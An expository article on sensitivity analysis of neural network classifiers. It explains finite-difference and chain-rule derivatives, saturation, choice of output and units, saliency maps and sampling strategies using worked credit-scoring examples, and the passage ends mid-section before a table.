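# Sensitivity analysis of neural network classifiers: measuring how input features influence the output

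## What sensitivity analysis asks of a classifier

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. Engineers, hydrologists and economists use it on simulations too complicated to understand from their equations, and the European Union requires it when officials assess policies. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) traces the field's roots to the statistical design of experiments and its growth to the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers gained the computing power to run a model many times.

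A neural network classifier is a model of this kind. To measure its sensitivity, we run the trained network on an input, change something in that input, run the network again, and compare the two outputs. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which input to start from, what to change, and how to interpret the many small differences that result.

### What a feed-forward classifier computes

A classifier takes a description of an object and returns a class. Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, gives typical examples, such as deciding whether to lend to a client, whether a patient has breast cancer, or whether an aircraft engine is faulty. The description, called a pattern, is a list of numbers with one value for each feature. A feature might be an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel.

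In a feed-forward network the computation runs in one direction, from the features through one or more layers of "hidden" units to the outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. The traditional choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−a), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The output layer then forms weighted sums of the hidden values, one for each class. These sums are the class scores. They can take any value, so a last step (the softmax) squeezes them into class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With one hidden layer the whole calculation is:

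```
hidden value j      = sigmoid( constant j + sum over k of weight jk × feature k )
class score i       = constant i + sum over j of weight ij × hidden value j
class probability i = exp(class score i) / sum of exp(class score) over all classes
```

The predicted class is normally the one with the highest probability. A classifier with two classes needs only one score, s. If the other class's score is fixed at 0, the softmax becomes e^s/(e^s + 1), which is the sigmoid of s.

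Training adjusts a network's weights until its probabilities fit a collection of labelled patterns. The kind of sensitivity analysis described here begins after training and treats the network as a fixed function whose weights no longer change.

Consider a credit classifier with two features, income (x1) and savings (x2), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its approval probability is

sigmoid(4·x1 + 2·x2 − 3).

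The class score for approval is the expression inside the brackets. The lender approves when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the score is above zero.

This network has no hidden layer, so a single weight connects each feature to the score and shows the strength and direction of its effect. *A neural network with expert system functionality* (Levey, 1992), a patent application from the American firm HNC, explains that this is no longer true when a network has hidden units. An output can then rise and later fall as an input grows, or respond to one input only when another has a certain value, and no single weight shows either pattern. The application's example is loan scoring, where a refusal has to come with an explanation.

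### The question

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a classifier's output would change if an input feature were different. The sensitivity is the change in a chosen output per unit change in an input, at a specified input pattern.

Klimasauskas, in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, an April 1991 article for programmers, works through an invented example. A network outputs 0.3 for a loan applicant, and any output under 0.5 means refusal. Raising the applicant's income by 10 percent lifts the output to 0.60, cutting expenses by 10 percent lifts it to 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting lifts it only to 0.31. Klimasauskas concludes that low income is the main reason for the refusal and that high expenses may be a secondary one. The comparison is loose because a 10 percent rise in income and a switch from renting to owning are not obviously equal steps, but the form of the answer is clear enough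 for an applicant to use.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling about an Austrian whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that merely handing over the algorithm does not explain such a decision, but that it could be appropriate to tell the person the extent to which a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to sensitivity analysis, but it concerns changes that would take the applicant across the decision threshold, whereas a sensitivity is a rate of change at the applicant's present position. When the threshold is far away, the sensitivity may not show which changes would cross it.

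The procedure also relies on assumptions about the system under study. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) lists three: that the analyst can run the system on new inputs, that the system treats artificial inputs as it treats real ones, and that its output is continuous and usually moves when a few features change. A system that answers only yes or no violates the third assumption, because most small changes leave its answer the same. This is one reason to measure a score or a probability when the network provides one.

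### Neighbouring questions with different answers

"Sensitivity analysis" also refers to several other investigations, which Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, sorts by what changes and what responds. For example, an analyst can perturb the weights while keeping the input fixed. Hardware designers do this to check that a network built in circuitry will tolerate small errors in its weights, and others do it to find weights they can delete. Neither use directly explains why an applicant was refused.

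Or the analyst can watch the training error instead of the output. The two are easy to confuse because a simple formula connects them. Take a network with one output o, a correct answer t, and the squared error E = ½(t − o)². The derivative of the error with respect to a feature x is

dE/dx = −(t − o) · do/dx.

If the network gets this pattern exactly right, t − o is zero and so is the sensitivity of the error, however steeply the output responds to x. Computing the error also requires the correct answer, which a lender does not have when deciding on a new applicant. Differentiating the error a second time gives (do/dx)² − (t − o) · d²o/dx², and the second term nearly vanishes when the network fits well. Engelbrecht applies this relationship to weights and hidden units as well as inputs, and uses it to argue that the error-based and output-based approaches rank a network's components in the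 same order of importance, and that the output-based approach takes less computation.

A subtler mistake is to confuse how much a feature changes the output with how much knowing the feature helps an observer predict the output. Suppose a lender records income in both euros and dollars, and the network uses only the euro figure. The dollar figure has a sensitivity of zero, but anyone who knew it could predict the network's decision just as well as from the euro figure. Rawal and colleagues base their method on how much a feature helps predict the output, and they class the most widely used explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, as variants of sensitivity analysis. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one pattern; SHAP averages a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features.) In their example, a model puts a 30-year-old's probability of diabetes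 at 0.235. According to SHAP, the person's age raises the probability, but according to their method, learning the age should lower one's estimate of what the model will predict. These results are compatible because SHAP measures the age's contribution to the output, while their method measures how knowing the age changes an observer's prediction of it.

Finally, sensitivity analysis describes only the model's behavior. It cannot show whether extra income would actually make a borrower more likely to repay because, as Scholbeck and colleagues point out, drawing causal conclusions about the world from a predictive model requires further causal assumptions.

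### One decision or the whole model

An applicant refused by a bank wants to know which features influenced that decision. A regulator, or the bank's risk department, may want to know which features the model relies on in general. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) use the standard terms "local" for an explanation of an individual prediction and "global" for an explanation of the model's behaviour across all its inputs.

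Local and global sensitivity are not interchangeable. Klimasauskas warned that his figures held only for the current inputs, and that for another applicant the most important factor might be renting or owning. A feature with no effect at one input pattern may have a large effect at another. Going from local to global is also complicated because, as Scholbeck and colleagues observe, global sensitivity, unlike local sensitivity, has no single definition, and the methods called global differ considerably.

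Some methods fall between the two. Amoukou and Brunel describe a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. When feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 have no effect on the output. SHAP, which is presented as a local method, can still give them credit because it averages over cases in which feature 6 is positive. This credit grows with the probability that feature 6 is positive in the population. The applicant's explanation therefore contains some information about how the model treats other people, and the score does not separate that information from the rest.

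Corbett-Clark doubted that sensitivity analysis explains single decisions. He thought it gives insight into the network's overall solution but does not show why the network put a particular pattern in a particular class, and for that he wanted if-then rules. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as an explanation. His objection is strong if an explanation must state conditions sufficient for the decision, since a list of sensitivities never does. It is weaker if the applicant wants to know what would have to be different, which Klimasauskas's figures do address.

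### Where the method came from

Engelbrecht derives sensitivity analysis from perturbation analysis, the study of how a function behaves in a small region around a point. The mathematics is the Taylor expansion. For a function f and a small change d,

f(x + d) = f(x) + d·f′(x) + (d²/2)·f″(x) + …

When d is small enough, the terms after the first derivative hardly matter, so f′(x) describes the response almost completely. Klimasauskas said he borrowed the technique from nonparametric statistics.

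Sensitivity analysis of neural networks goes back to the 1960s, when the engineer Bernard Widrow studied how likely a network was to misclassify when its weights were slightly off. By the late 1980s researchers were also using it to explain a network's answers. Corbett-Clark's review cites an early example, a medical diagnosis system that Saito and Nakano described in 1988, which switched individual symptoms on and off and recorded the effect on the network's diagnosis. Levey's application, first filed in July 1990, mentions the technique as one existing attempt at explanation. Klimasauskas then published a procedure for programmers, with working C code. It adds a small amount, which he called the "dither", to the first input and recomputes the outputs, then subtracts a small amount and recomputes them again. It divides the difference between the two results by the total change in the input,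 and repeats these steps for each remaining input. For a network with N inputs and M outputs, this produces an M-by-N table of sensitivities.

Tiong Hwee Goh's 1993 paper, from the same period, added up such responses over a whole data set. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, Baron (1994) listed sensitivity analysis among the established ways of getting knowledge out of a network, alongside studying its hidden units, extracting if-then rules, and extracting automata (simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols). His main example was a 1992 study by Guo and Uhrig, who had trained a network to predict a nuclear power plant's heat rate, a measure of its thermal performance. They used the network's derivatives to rank the plant variables by their influence on the predicted heat rate. Baron noted that they offered no comparison with classical statistical methods. Engelbrecht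 later filed this study and Goh's under "causal inference", which overstates what they did, since both measured the response of a model.

### Four choices

These early studies follow the same procedure but differ in the details. Each had to choose which output to watch, at which inputs to measure it, which change to the inputs to consider, and how to combine the results. An earlier framework by Scholbeck and co-authors divides the work similarly, into sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation.

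| Study | Which output | At which inputs | Along which change | Combined how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klimasauskas, credit example | Credit output | One applicant | One feature at a time, mostly by 10 percent | Not combined |
| Saito and Nakano, first measure | Disease output | A patient with no other symptoms | One symptom switched on | Not combined |
| Saito and Nakano, second measure | Disease output | Every patient in the data | One symptom changed | Average |
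| Guo and Uhrig | Predicted heat rate | Every input pattern | A vanishingly small change in one variable (the derivative) | Average |

Saito and Nakano's two measures show how much the results can depend on these settings. Both measure how the same output changes when one symptom is altered. But a symptom that matters only when another is present will score zero on the first measure, where all other symptoms are absent, and may score high on the second.

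## Measuring the response to one small change

All of these studies start from individual sensitivities. An analyst can measure one by running the network with and without a small change to the input and subtracting the outputs, which works on any system that accepts new inputs. The analyst can also calculate the derivative from the network's weights, which gives an exact answer but requires access to those weights.

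### Subtracting two runs

A finite difference estimates a derivative from two evaluations a small step apart. Write o(x) for the output when the feature of interest has the value x and every other feature stays where it is, and h for the step. The two usual versions are:

```
one-sided difference:  ( o(x + h) − o(x) ) / h
central difference:    ( o(x + h) − o(x − h) ) / (2h)
```

Klimasauskas's "dither" is a central difference.

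The credit classifier from the previous section, sigmoid(4·x1 + 2·x2 − 3), gives an applicant with income 0.5 and savings 0.5 an approval probability of 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid at a probability p is p(1 − p), here 0.25, so the true derivatives are 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 for income and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for savings. Without the formula, we could estimate them by changing one input at a time. Raising income by 0.1 raises the probability to 0.5987, and dividing the increase by 0.1 gives 0.987. The same step in savings gives 0.498. Both estimates are a little low because the sigmoid is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and flattens on either side.

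At this pattern the central difference gives the same figures, since the curve is symmetric about its middle. Elsewhere the two versions differ. For an applicant with income 0.75 and savings 0.5, the true derivative for income is 0.7864, and the estimates are:

| Step | One-sided | Error | Central | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7113 | −0.0752 | 0.7826 | −0.0038 |
| 0.05 | 0.7493 | −0.0371 | 0.7855 | −0.0009 |

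Halving the step halves the one-sided difference's error and quarters the central difference's error. This follows from the Taylor expansion, as set out in the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). The one-sided difference equals the derivative plus (h/2) times the second derivative, plus smaller terms. In the central difference, the second-derivative terms from the two sides cancel, and the largest remaining error is (h²/6) times the third derivative. Both errors are called truncation errors because they come from cutting the expansion short.

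### How small to make the step

The smallest step the computer can represent would minimize truncation error, but rounding error grows as the step h shrinks. A computed function is accurate to about 7 significant figures in single precision and 15 or 16 in double precision, according to notes from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. If rounding shifts the two outputs by ε1 and ε2, it adds an error of (ε1 − ε2)/h to the one-sided difference.

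In the credit example, the probability is near 0.5, where single-precision numbers lie about 0.00000006 apart. Raising income by 0.0000001 should raise the probability by 0.0000001, but the computed change can only be a whole number of those gaps. The estimated sensitivity is therefore a multiple of about 0.6, such as 0, 0.6 or 1.2, instead of the correct 1.0.

The best step balances the two errors. If each output may be wrong by up to ε, the total error of a one-sided difference is at most about

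(h/2)·|o″| + 2ε/h,

and this is smallest at h = 2√(ε/|o″|). When the output and its curvature are both of ordinary size, that is close to the square root of the machine precision, a rule that also appears in an article from the programmers' association ACCU. In double precision the step is then about 0.00000001, and in single precision about 0.0003. The error left over is of roughly the same size as the step, so a one-sided difference can recover only about half of the digits the computer carries. The same balancing for a central difference gives a step near the cube root of the machine precision, about 0.005 in single precision. All these figures assume a feature on a scale of about 1. An income in dollars needs a proportionally larger step.

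Most explanations need less accuracy than this. A step of 0.01 would put the one-sided estimate in the table within 1 percent of the true value, and explanations given to applicants are no more precise than that. The square-root rule is mainly useful as a reminder that a smaller step is not always better.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* describes the complex-step method, which avoids the subtraction. The method adds an imaginary number ih to the feature, runs the network once in complex arithmetic, and divides the imaginary part of the output by h. Without the subtraction there is no cancellation error, so h can be tiny. Every operation in the network must make sense for complex numbers. The sigmoid does, but many modern networks choose the larger of two values at some point, and "larger" has no clear meaning for complex numbers because they have no natural order.

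### The exact derivative

With the weights in hand, an analyst can follow a small change through the network and write down what happens to it at each stage. Take one hidden layer. Let v_jk be the weight from feature k to hidden unit j, y_j the value of that hidden unit, w_ij the weight from hidden unit j to class score i, and o_i the output. The networks in Engelbrecht's thesis apply a separate sigmoid to each output, so o_i is the sigmoid of score i. If feature k rises by a small amount d:

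1. The total entering hidden unit j rises by v_jk · d.
2. The hidden value rises by that amount times the slope of its sigmoid, y_j(1 − y_j).
3. Score i collects these changes from all the hidden units, each multiplied by w_ij.
4. The output changes by the change in its score times the slope of the last sigmoid, o_i(1 − o_i).

Dividing by d gives the sensitivity:

```
do_i/dx_k = o_i(1 − o_i) × sum over j of [ w_ij × y_j(1 − y_j) × v_jk ]
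```

Engelbrecht writes all of these at once as a product of matrices,

**S = F′(output) · W · F′(hidden) · V**

where S has one row for each output and one column for each feature. V holds the weights from the features to the hidden units, and W those from the hidden units to the scores. The two F′ matrices have slopes along their diagonals and zeros elsewhere: F′(hidden) contains y_j(1 − y_j) for each hidden unit, and F′(output) contains o_i(1 − o_i) for each output. Training fixes V and W. The slopes depend on the pattern, and they are the only reason why a feature's sensitivity varies from one applicant to another.

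A second invented credit network illustrates these factors. Its features are income and debt. Its first hidden unit computes sigmoid(6·income − 3), and its second computes sigmoid(2·income + 4·debt − 3). The approval score is 3 times the first hidden value, minus 2 times the second, minus 0.5. When income and debt are both 0.5, both hidden values are 0.5 and both hidden slopes are 0.25. Income affects the score through both hidden units. The first contributes 3 × 0.25 × 6 = 4.5 and the second −2 × 0.25 × 2 = −1, so the score's derivative with respect to income is 3.5. Debt affects the score only through the second unit, so its derivative is −2 × 0.25 × 4 = −2. The score here is 0, so the approval probability is 0.5 and the final slope is 0.25. Multiplying the score's derivatives by this slope gives the probability's derivatives, 0.875 for income and −0.5 for debt.

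Each extra layer adds another weight matrix and another slope matrix to the product. *NeuralSens*, a package for the statistics language R (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022), computes this product for any number of layers. Other activation functions change only the slopes. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total if positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is therefore 1 or 0, so a hidden unit either passes a small change on in full or blocks it.

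The softmax needs one more adjustment, because each class probability depends on every class score. F′(output) then has entries off the diagonal as well, and the sensitivity of class probability p_i becomes

```
dp_i/dx = p_i × ( ds_i/dx − sum over all classes m of [ p_m × ds_m/dx ] )
```

where s_m is the score of class m. A class gains probability when its own score rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the scores.

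The gradient is the list of one output's derivatives with respect to each feature. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) applies the Taylor approximation to all the features at once. Close to one pattern, the change in the output is approximately the sum of each feature's derivative times the change in that feature. For the first credit applicant, whose derivatives are 1.0 for income and 0.5 for savings, the effects of a 0.02 rise in income and a 0.04 fall in savings cancel, as the approximation implies.

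### What each method costs

A one-sided difference for a network with P features takes P + 1 runs, one at the original pattern and one for each feature. A central difference takes 2P runs. For a credit-card data set with 23 features that Horel and colleagues analysed, the two methods take 24 and 46 runs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, they take about 150,000 and 300,000.

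Multiplying the matrices in order from output to input takes much less computation. For a single output, F′(output)·W has one row, so multiplying it by F′(hidden) and then by V only requires multiplying a row by a matrix at each step. This is about as much work as running the network forward. The method is called reverse-mode differentiation. Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, applies the same calculation to the training error, and the same backward pass can compute the derivatives for the input features.

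Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, give the cost of reverse mode as less than 6 times the cost of one evaluation for each output, and typically 2 to 3 times, however many features there are. They also timed the methods on a formula from chemistry, the free energy of a mixed fluid. Each entry below is the time for a full gradient, as a multiple of one evaluation of the same formula:

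| Method | 1 variable | 8 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 1.08 | 6.93 | 28.63 |
| Chain rule, one input at a time | 1.34 | 2.66 | 7.69 |
| Chain rule, reverse mode | 1.52 | 2.16 | 1.96 |

Engelbrecht described exact derivatives as more accurate than finite differences but needing more computation. In the timings, exact derivatives were slower only for a function of one variable. With eight variables, computing them in reverse mode was already about three times faster than using finite differences.

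Reverse mode must store the intermediate values from the forward run, and it needs a separate backward pass for each output. Each forward run produces every output, so finite differences are the better choice for finding all the derivatives of a network with ten features and a thousand classes, because they need eleven forward runs rather than a thousand backward passes. This is rarely needed, since most explanations concern one or two classes.

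Speed matters most when an analyst wants sensitivities at many patterns. Horel and colleagues computed them for 25,000 credit-card customers in half a second, whereas LIME took six hours. LIME still took less than a second per customer, so it would be fast enough to explain one refusal.

Finite differences are still useful when the analyst can query a system but cannot see inside it, as may happen when an outsider audits a lender's model. They also provide an independent check on derivative code, since a mistake in the chain rule will usually make the computed derivative disagree with the finite-difference estimate.

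### Saturation and the choice of output

Now move the first applicant to the top of both scales, with income 1 and savings 1. The score rises from 0 to 3 and the approval probability to 0.953. The slope p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.045, and the derivatives of the probability fall with it:

| Pattern | Probability | Probability's derivatives (income, savings) | Score's derivatives (income, savings) |
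|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 | 4, 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.953 | 0.181, 0.090 | 4, 2 |

This flattening is called saturation. Income affects the score as much as before, but a probability near 1 has little room left to rise. At a probability of 0.999 the slope is about 0.001, so an applicant's sensitivities could all be close to zero because the evidence for approval is very strong. Past a score of about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, and a finite difference with a small step returns zero for every feature.

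Both columns of derivatives are correct, but they suit different purposes. If the lender sets the interest rate from the probability, the applicant at the top gains little from more income, and 0.181 is the relevant figure. If the aim is to find out what the network uses as evidence, the derivatives of the score are better, since they do not shrink just because the network is confident.

With two classes, the features at a single pattern rank the same whether one uses the score or the probability, because the slope of the probability with respect to the score multiplies every derivative equally. Horel and colleagues report each feature's squared derivative as a percentage of the total, which for this network gives income 80 percent and savings 20 percent at both patterns with either measure. These percentages do not show that the probability is less than a fifth as sensitive at the second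 pattern as at the first. The choice of measure matters more when an analyst compares or averages patterns, because using the probability gives little weight to cases the network classifies confidently.

With three or more classes, a change in a feature can move a class's score and its probability in opposite directions. Suppose a lender's network classifies applications as small loan, large loan or refusal, and gives an applicant probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. One unit of income adds 4 to the small-loan score, 6 to the large-loan score and nothing to the refusal score. The weighted average of these slopes is 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8, so the small-loan probability changes at a rate of 0.3 × (4 − 4.8) = −0.24. Extra income raises the small-loan score but lowers the small-loan probability, because it raises the large-loan score more.

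In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to generate images that a classifier would assign strongly to a chosen class. They maximised the class score rather than the probability, because a procedure can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear.

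The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same quantity to all of them changes no probability. For example, adding 10 × income to each of the three loan scores leaves every prediction unchanged but raises each score's sensitivity to income by 10. Part of any one score's sensitivity may therefore be an accident of training with no bearing on the decision.

The difference between two scores avoids this, because anything common to both scores cancels. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. This difference is suited to questions that compare two classes, such as why the applicant got a small loan instead of a large one. In that example, its sensitivity to income is 4 − 6 = −2. The credit classifier's single score is already such a difference.

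Saturation can also occur inside the network, and measuring sensitivity at the score does not avoid it. In the second credit network, raising income from 0.5 to 1 while debt stays at 0.5 puts the first hidden unit near the top of its sigmoid. The contribution of that unit's route from income to the score falls from 4.5 to 0.81. The second route contributes −0.79, so the two nearly cancel, and the score's sensitivity to income drops from 3.5 to 0.03. Halving the income would still lower the approval probability from 0.71 to the threshold of 0.5, but an analyst who saw only the sensitivity might tell the applicant that income played no part. Finding such effects requires testing larger changes than a derivative considers.

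The predicted class is the least useful output to differentiate, because its derivative is zero everywhere except on the class boundary, where it does not exist. With refusal coded as 0, approval as 1 and savings held at 0.5, the first credit network outputs 1 for any income above 0.5 and 0 for any income below it. At an income of 0.6, every step smaller than 0.1 leaves the class at 1, so the derivative is zero. At an income of 0.5, which is on the boundary, an upward step of 0.1 gives (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10, a step of 0.01 gives 100, and the estimate keeps growing as the step shrinks.

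### Units

The size of a sensitivity depends on the unit of the input. Suppose that the 0-to-1 scales in the first credit network stand for incomes up to $200,000 and savings up to $50,000, and that one standard deviation among the lender's applicants is $40,000 of income and $10,000 of savings. At the pattern (0.5, 0.5) the sensitivities of the approval probability are:

| Unit of change | Income | Savings | Larger |
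|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | Savings |
| One standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.10 | Income |

For the same network and applicant, a dollar of savings moves the probability twice as far as a dollar of income, but a typical difference in income moves it twice as far as a typical difference in savings, because incomes vary more from person to person. Multiplying the derivative by the number of old units in one new unit converts it to the new unit.

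Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the features first, because differences in scale may otherwise make the derivatives misleading. That is sensible when the features have different kinds of units, such as years of age and dollars of debt. But the ranking then depends on the population, because standard deviations vary between populations. If a lender's customers had similar incomes but very different savings, normalising could reverse the second row even though the network was the same. Dollars are a better unit than standard deviations for an applicant deciding where to put the next thousand dollars.

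Klimasauskas's 10 percent steps are another choice of unit, and their size depends on the individual. They measure the effect of a proportional change, so the measured effect of savings is zero for someone who has none.

### The same measurement for every pixel

In an image classifier the features share a unit, so most of the scaling problem goes away, but there are far too many of them to read as a list. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues displayed the gradient as a picture. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on 1.2 million labelled images. For a given photograph they took the score of the highest-scoring class and computed its derivative with respect to every input value in a single backward pass. Each pixel had three derivatives, for red, green and blue. They discarded the signs, kept the largest of the three, and put it at the pixel's position. (They averaged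 ten such maps, made from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.)

A bright spot on this gradient map, or saliency map, marks a pixel where a small change in brightness would change the class score a lot. Because the map omits the gradient's sign, it does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. A bright spot also does not show that the pixel contributed much to the current score, just as the income sensitivity of 0.03 did not show that income was unimportant.

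Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to fall on the object, and they tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. They used each map to guess roughly which pixels were object and which were background, and a standard colour-segmentation program completed the outline. The method was wrong on 46.4 percent of the test images, against 29.9 percent for the winning entry, which was trained on images with the objects' positions marked, whereas the gradient method was trained only on class labels. The maps evidently contain information about where the object is, although the segmentation program accounts for some of the accuracy. Separate tests are needed to establish whether such a map faithfully describes the network.

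Pixel-by-pixel subtraction is still in use. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) applied it to VGG-16, an image network with five blocks of layers, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They slightly raised one colour value of one pixel and recorded the change in the overall size of each block's output. The first block responded differently to the three colours, while the fourth responded to all three in much the same way. Miao and Matveev infer that the early layers handle colour and the later ones handle shape and texture.

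They also found that the sensitivities shrank with depth, and suggested that adding deeper layers may therefore be ineffective. This second inference is weak because each block's output has its own scale, so a smaller change in a later block may be just as large relative to that block's usual output. The same problem of scale arises for inputs when they are measured in dollars or in standard deviations.

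### Does a good fit give the right slopes?

The chain rule gives the exact slope of the network's output with respect to each input, which is enough to explain the network's decision. But analysts such as Guo and Uhrig, who studied a power plant, wanted to learn about the process that produced the data. This requires the network's slopes to match those of the real relationship between inputs and output.

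A network can fit a function's values closely and still get its slope wrong. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10. Engelbrecht cites mathematical results from the early 1990s showing that as a network converges to the target function, its derivatives converge as well. These results apply in the limit, though, and a real network stops training some way short of it.

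Engelbrecht ran a test on two formulas whose true slopes were known. Each had one input, z, between −1 and 1. The first was sin(2π(1 − z²)), with 240 training examples, and the second was e^(−3z)·sin(2πz(z − 1)) with random noise added, with 720 training examples. For each formula, he trained 50 networks on the same data from different starting weights, and in a separate experiment he trained another 50 on varying data. He then measured the correlation between the network's outputs and the true function, and between the network's slopes and the true slopes. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion.

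| Experiment (training data) | Function | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| First formula, same data each run | 0.994 | 0.938 |
| First formula, different data each run | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| Second formula, same data each run | 0.997 | 0.932 |

In the remaining experiment, on the second formula with varying data, the function's correlation was 0.999. The thesis lists the same averages for the derivative, to six decimals, which is probably a copying error. In all the experiments, results on held-out test data were close to those in the table.

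Engelbrecht considered the slopes acceptable and expected longer training to improve them, as long as the network did not memorise its examples. However, the gap in accuracy between the function and its slope is larger than the correlations suggest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common. For the second formula, the network missed about 0.5 percent of the variation in the function and about 13 percent of the variation in its slope. Correlation also ignores scale, so a network whose slopes were all half the true size would still score 1.

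Horel and colleagues generated 10,000 examples with five features from a formula that included the terms 2·X3 + X4 + X5/100, trained a network on most of them, and summarised its derivatives over the training data. The summary was twice as large for X3 as for X4, as it should be, and negligible for X5. This check is easier than Engelbrecht's because these terms have the same slope everywhere and the summary averages over thousands of patterns.

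Pizarroso and colleagues go further and state that any network which predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives, whatever its structure and training. This is reasonable in the limit, but Engelbrecht's results suggest that "precisely enough" is a demanding condition even with a single input. Both sets of experiments also fitted numerical quantities. For a classifier, the true slope would be that of a real probability, such as the probability that a borrower repays a loan. A lender never observes this probability, only whether each borrower repaid, so outside invented data there is usually no known true slope to check against.

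## Choosing the inputs at which to measure

The choice of pattern matters because the derivatives can differ greatly between patterns. In the income-and-debt network from the previous section, the derivatives of the score for an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.5 are 3.5 for income and −2 for debt. For an applicant with income 1 and the same debt, they are 0.03 and −1.57.

Van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg (2002) raised concerns about such differences in *Analysis of Neural Networks in Terms of Domain Functions*. They argued that most networks either have too many inputs for a readable table of sensitivities or are so nonlinear that the table holds for only a small part of the input space. They therefore thought the method suited mainly small networks. Their objection is fair if one table has to describe the whole network. It matters less to a refused applicant, who needs the sensitivities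 only at the pattern in the application. An analyst with a broader question can measure at more than one pattern.

### How far one measurement reaches

As the input changes, the gradients of the class scores change gradually in a sigmoid network but in jumps in a ReLU network. In a ReLU network, a linear region is a set of neighbouring inputs for which the same hidden units are switched on. Within a region, the class scores are linear functions of the features, so their gradients are constant. At its border, a unit switches on or off, and the gradients usually change abruptly.

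These regions can be tiny. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) measured the derivative of the class score with respect to a single pixel along the line between a photograph and a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue fluctuated strongly. A gradient measured at one photograph may therefore differ greatly from the gradient at a nearly identical one.

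### Grids and random points

One way to cover the whole input space is to evaluate the classifier on a grid. With 10 values for each feature, a classifier with two features needs 100 points, but one with 20 features needs 10^20, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion points per second. A coarser grid does not help much with images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so even two values for each would give about 10^925 points.

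Random sampling avoids this growth in the number of points. The analyst draws each feature's value uniformly at random between its minimum and maximum. The error of the average sensitivity then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of points, regardless of the number of features. With 10,000 points, the error is about 1 percent of the standard deviation of the sensitivity across points.

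Points sampled uniformly at random can fall far from the real data. Suppose that nearly all applicants lie in the middle half of the range for each of 20 features. A uniform random point has a chance of 0.5^20, or about one in a million, of lying in the middle half for every feature. Averaging over such points would describe how the network treats people who do not exist. For an image classifier, uniform random points look like coloured static. Uniform sampling makes more sense for an engineering simulation whose operator can set every input independently.

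### Measuring at real patterns

The natural place to measure sensitivity when explaining one decision is the input that led to it. This requires no assumptions about other applicants, but the result may hold only very close to that input, and saturation may make an important feature appear irrelevant.

For a broader view, an analyst can measure at every pattern in a data set. Pizarroso and colleagues favour this approach because it uses combinations of values that occurred in the data and avoids losing information by summarising them first. It also gives common kinds of pattern more weight than rare ones, which is appropriate if the analyst wants to know how the network behaves across the population.

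It is less appropriate if the important cases are rare. If a lender approves 95 percent of applicants, refusals supply only 5 percent of the measurements, even though they most need explaining. Averaging can also hide differences between groups. Suppose half of the applicants resemble the applicant above with income 0.5 and half resemble the one with income 1. The average derivatives are 1.76 for income and −1.79 for debt, so the two features seem about equally strong, although they are not in either group.

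Measuring each group separately solves this problem but leaves fewer patterns for each measurement. The analyst must also decide how to define the groups. Grouping patterns by the class the network assigned shows how it reaches each decision, including when it is mistaken, while grouping them by their true class shows how it treats members of each class, including those it misclassifies.

Another option is to measure at patterns near the class boundary, such as applicants with an approval probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A small change in an input could reverse these decisions, so the sensitivities matter in practice. But if the network gives most patterns probabilities near 0 or 1, there may be few real patterns near the boundary, and those few may be unusual. The features that decide close cases may also differ from those that make most cases clear.

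Measuring at held-out test patterns is usually safer than measuring at training patterns. A network that has memorised some of its training examples may have distorted its output to fit them, so the slopes there may not be typical of new cases.

### Sweeping one feature

Another approach is to move one feature through its whole range and hold the others fixed. Sovan Lek and colleagues developed this method, the Lek profile, in the mid-1990s. *Sensitivity analysis for a neural network*, a tutorial with R code, describes how the analyst sets all the other features to their means, or to a quantile such as the minimum, 20th percentile or maximum, and plots the network's output against the feature being varied. Repeating this for several quantiles gives a set of curves.

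For the income-and-debt network, with debt held at three levels, the approval probabilities are:

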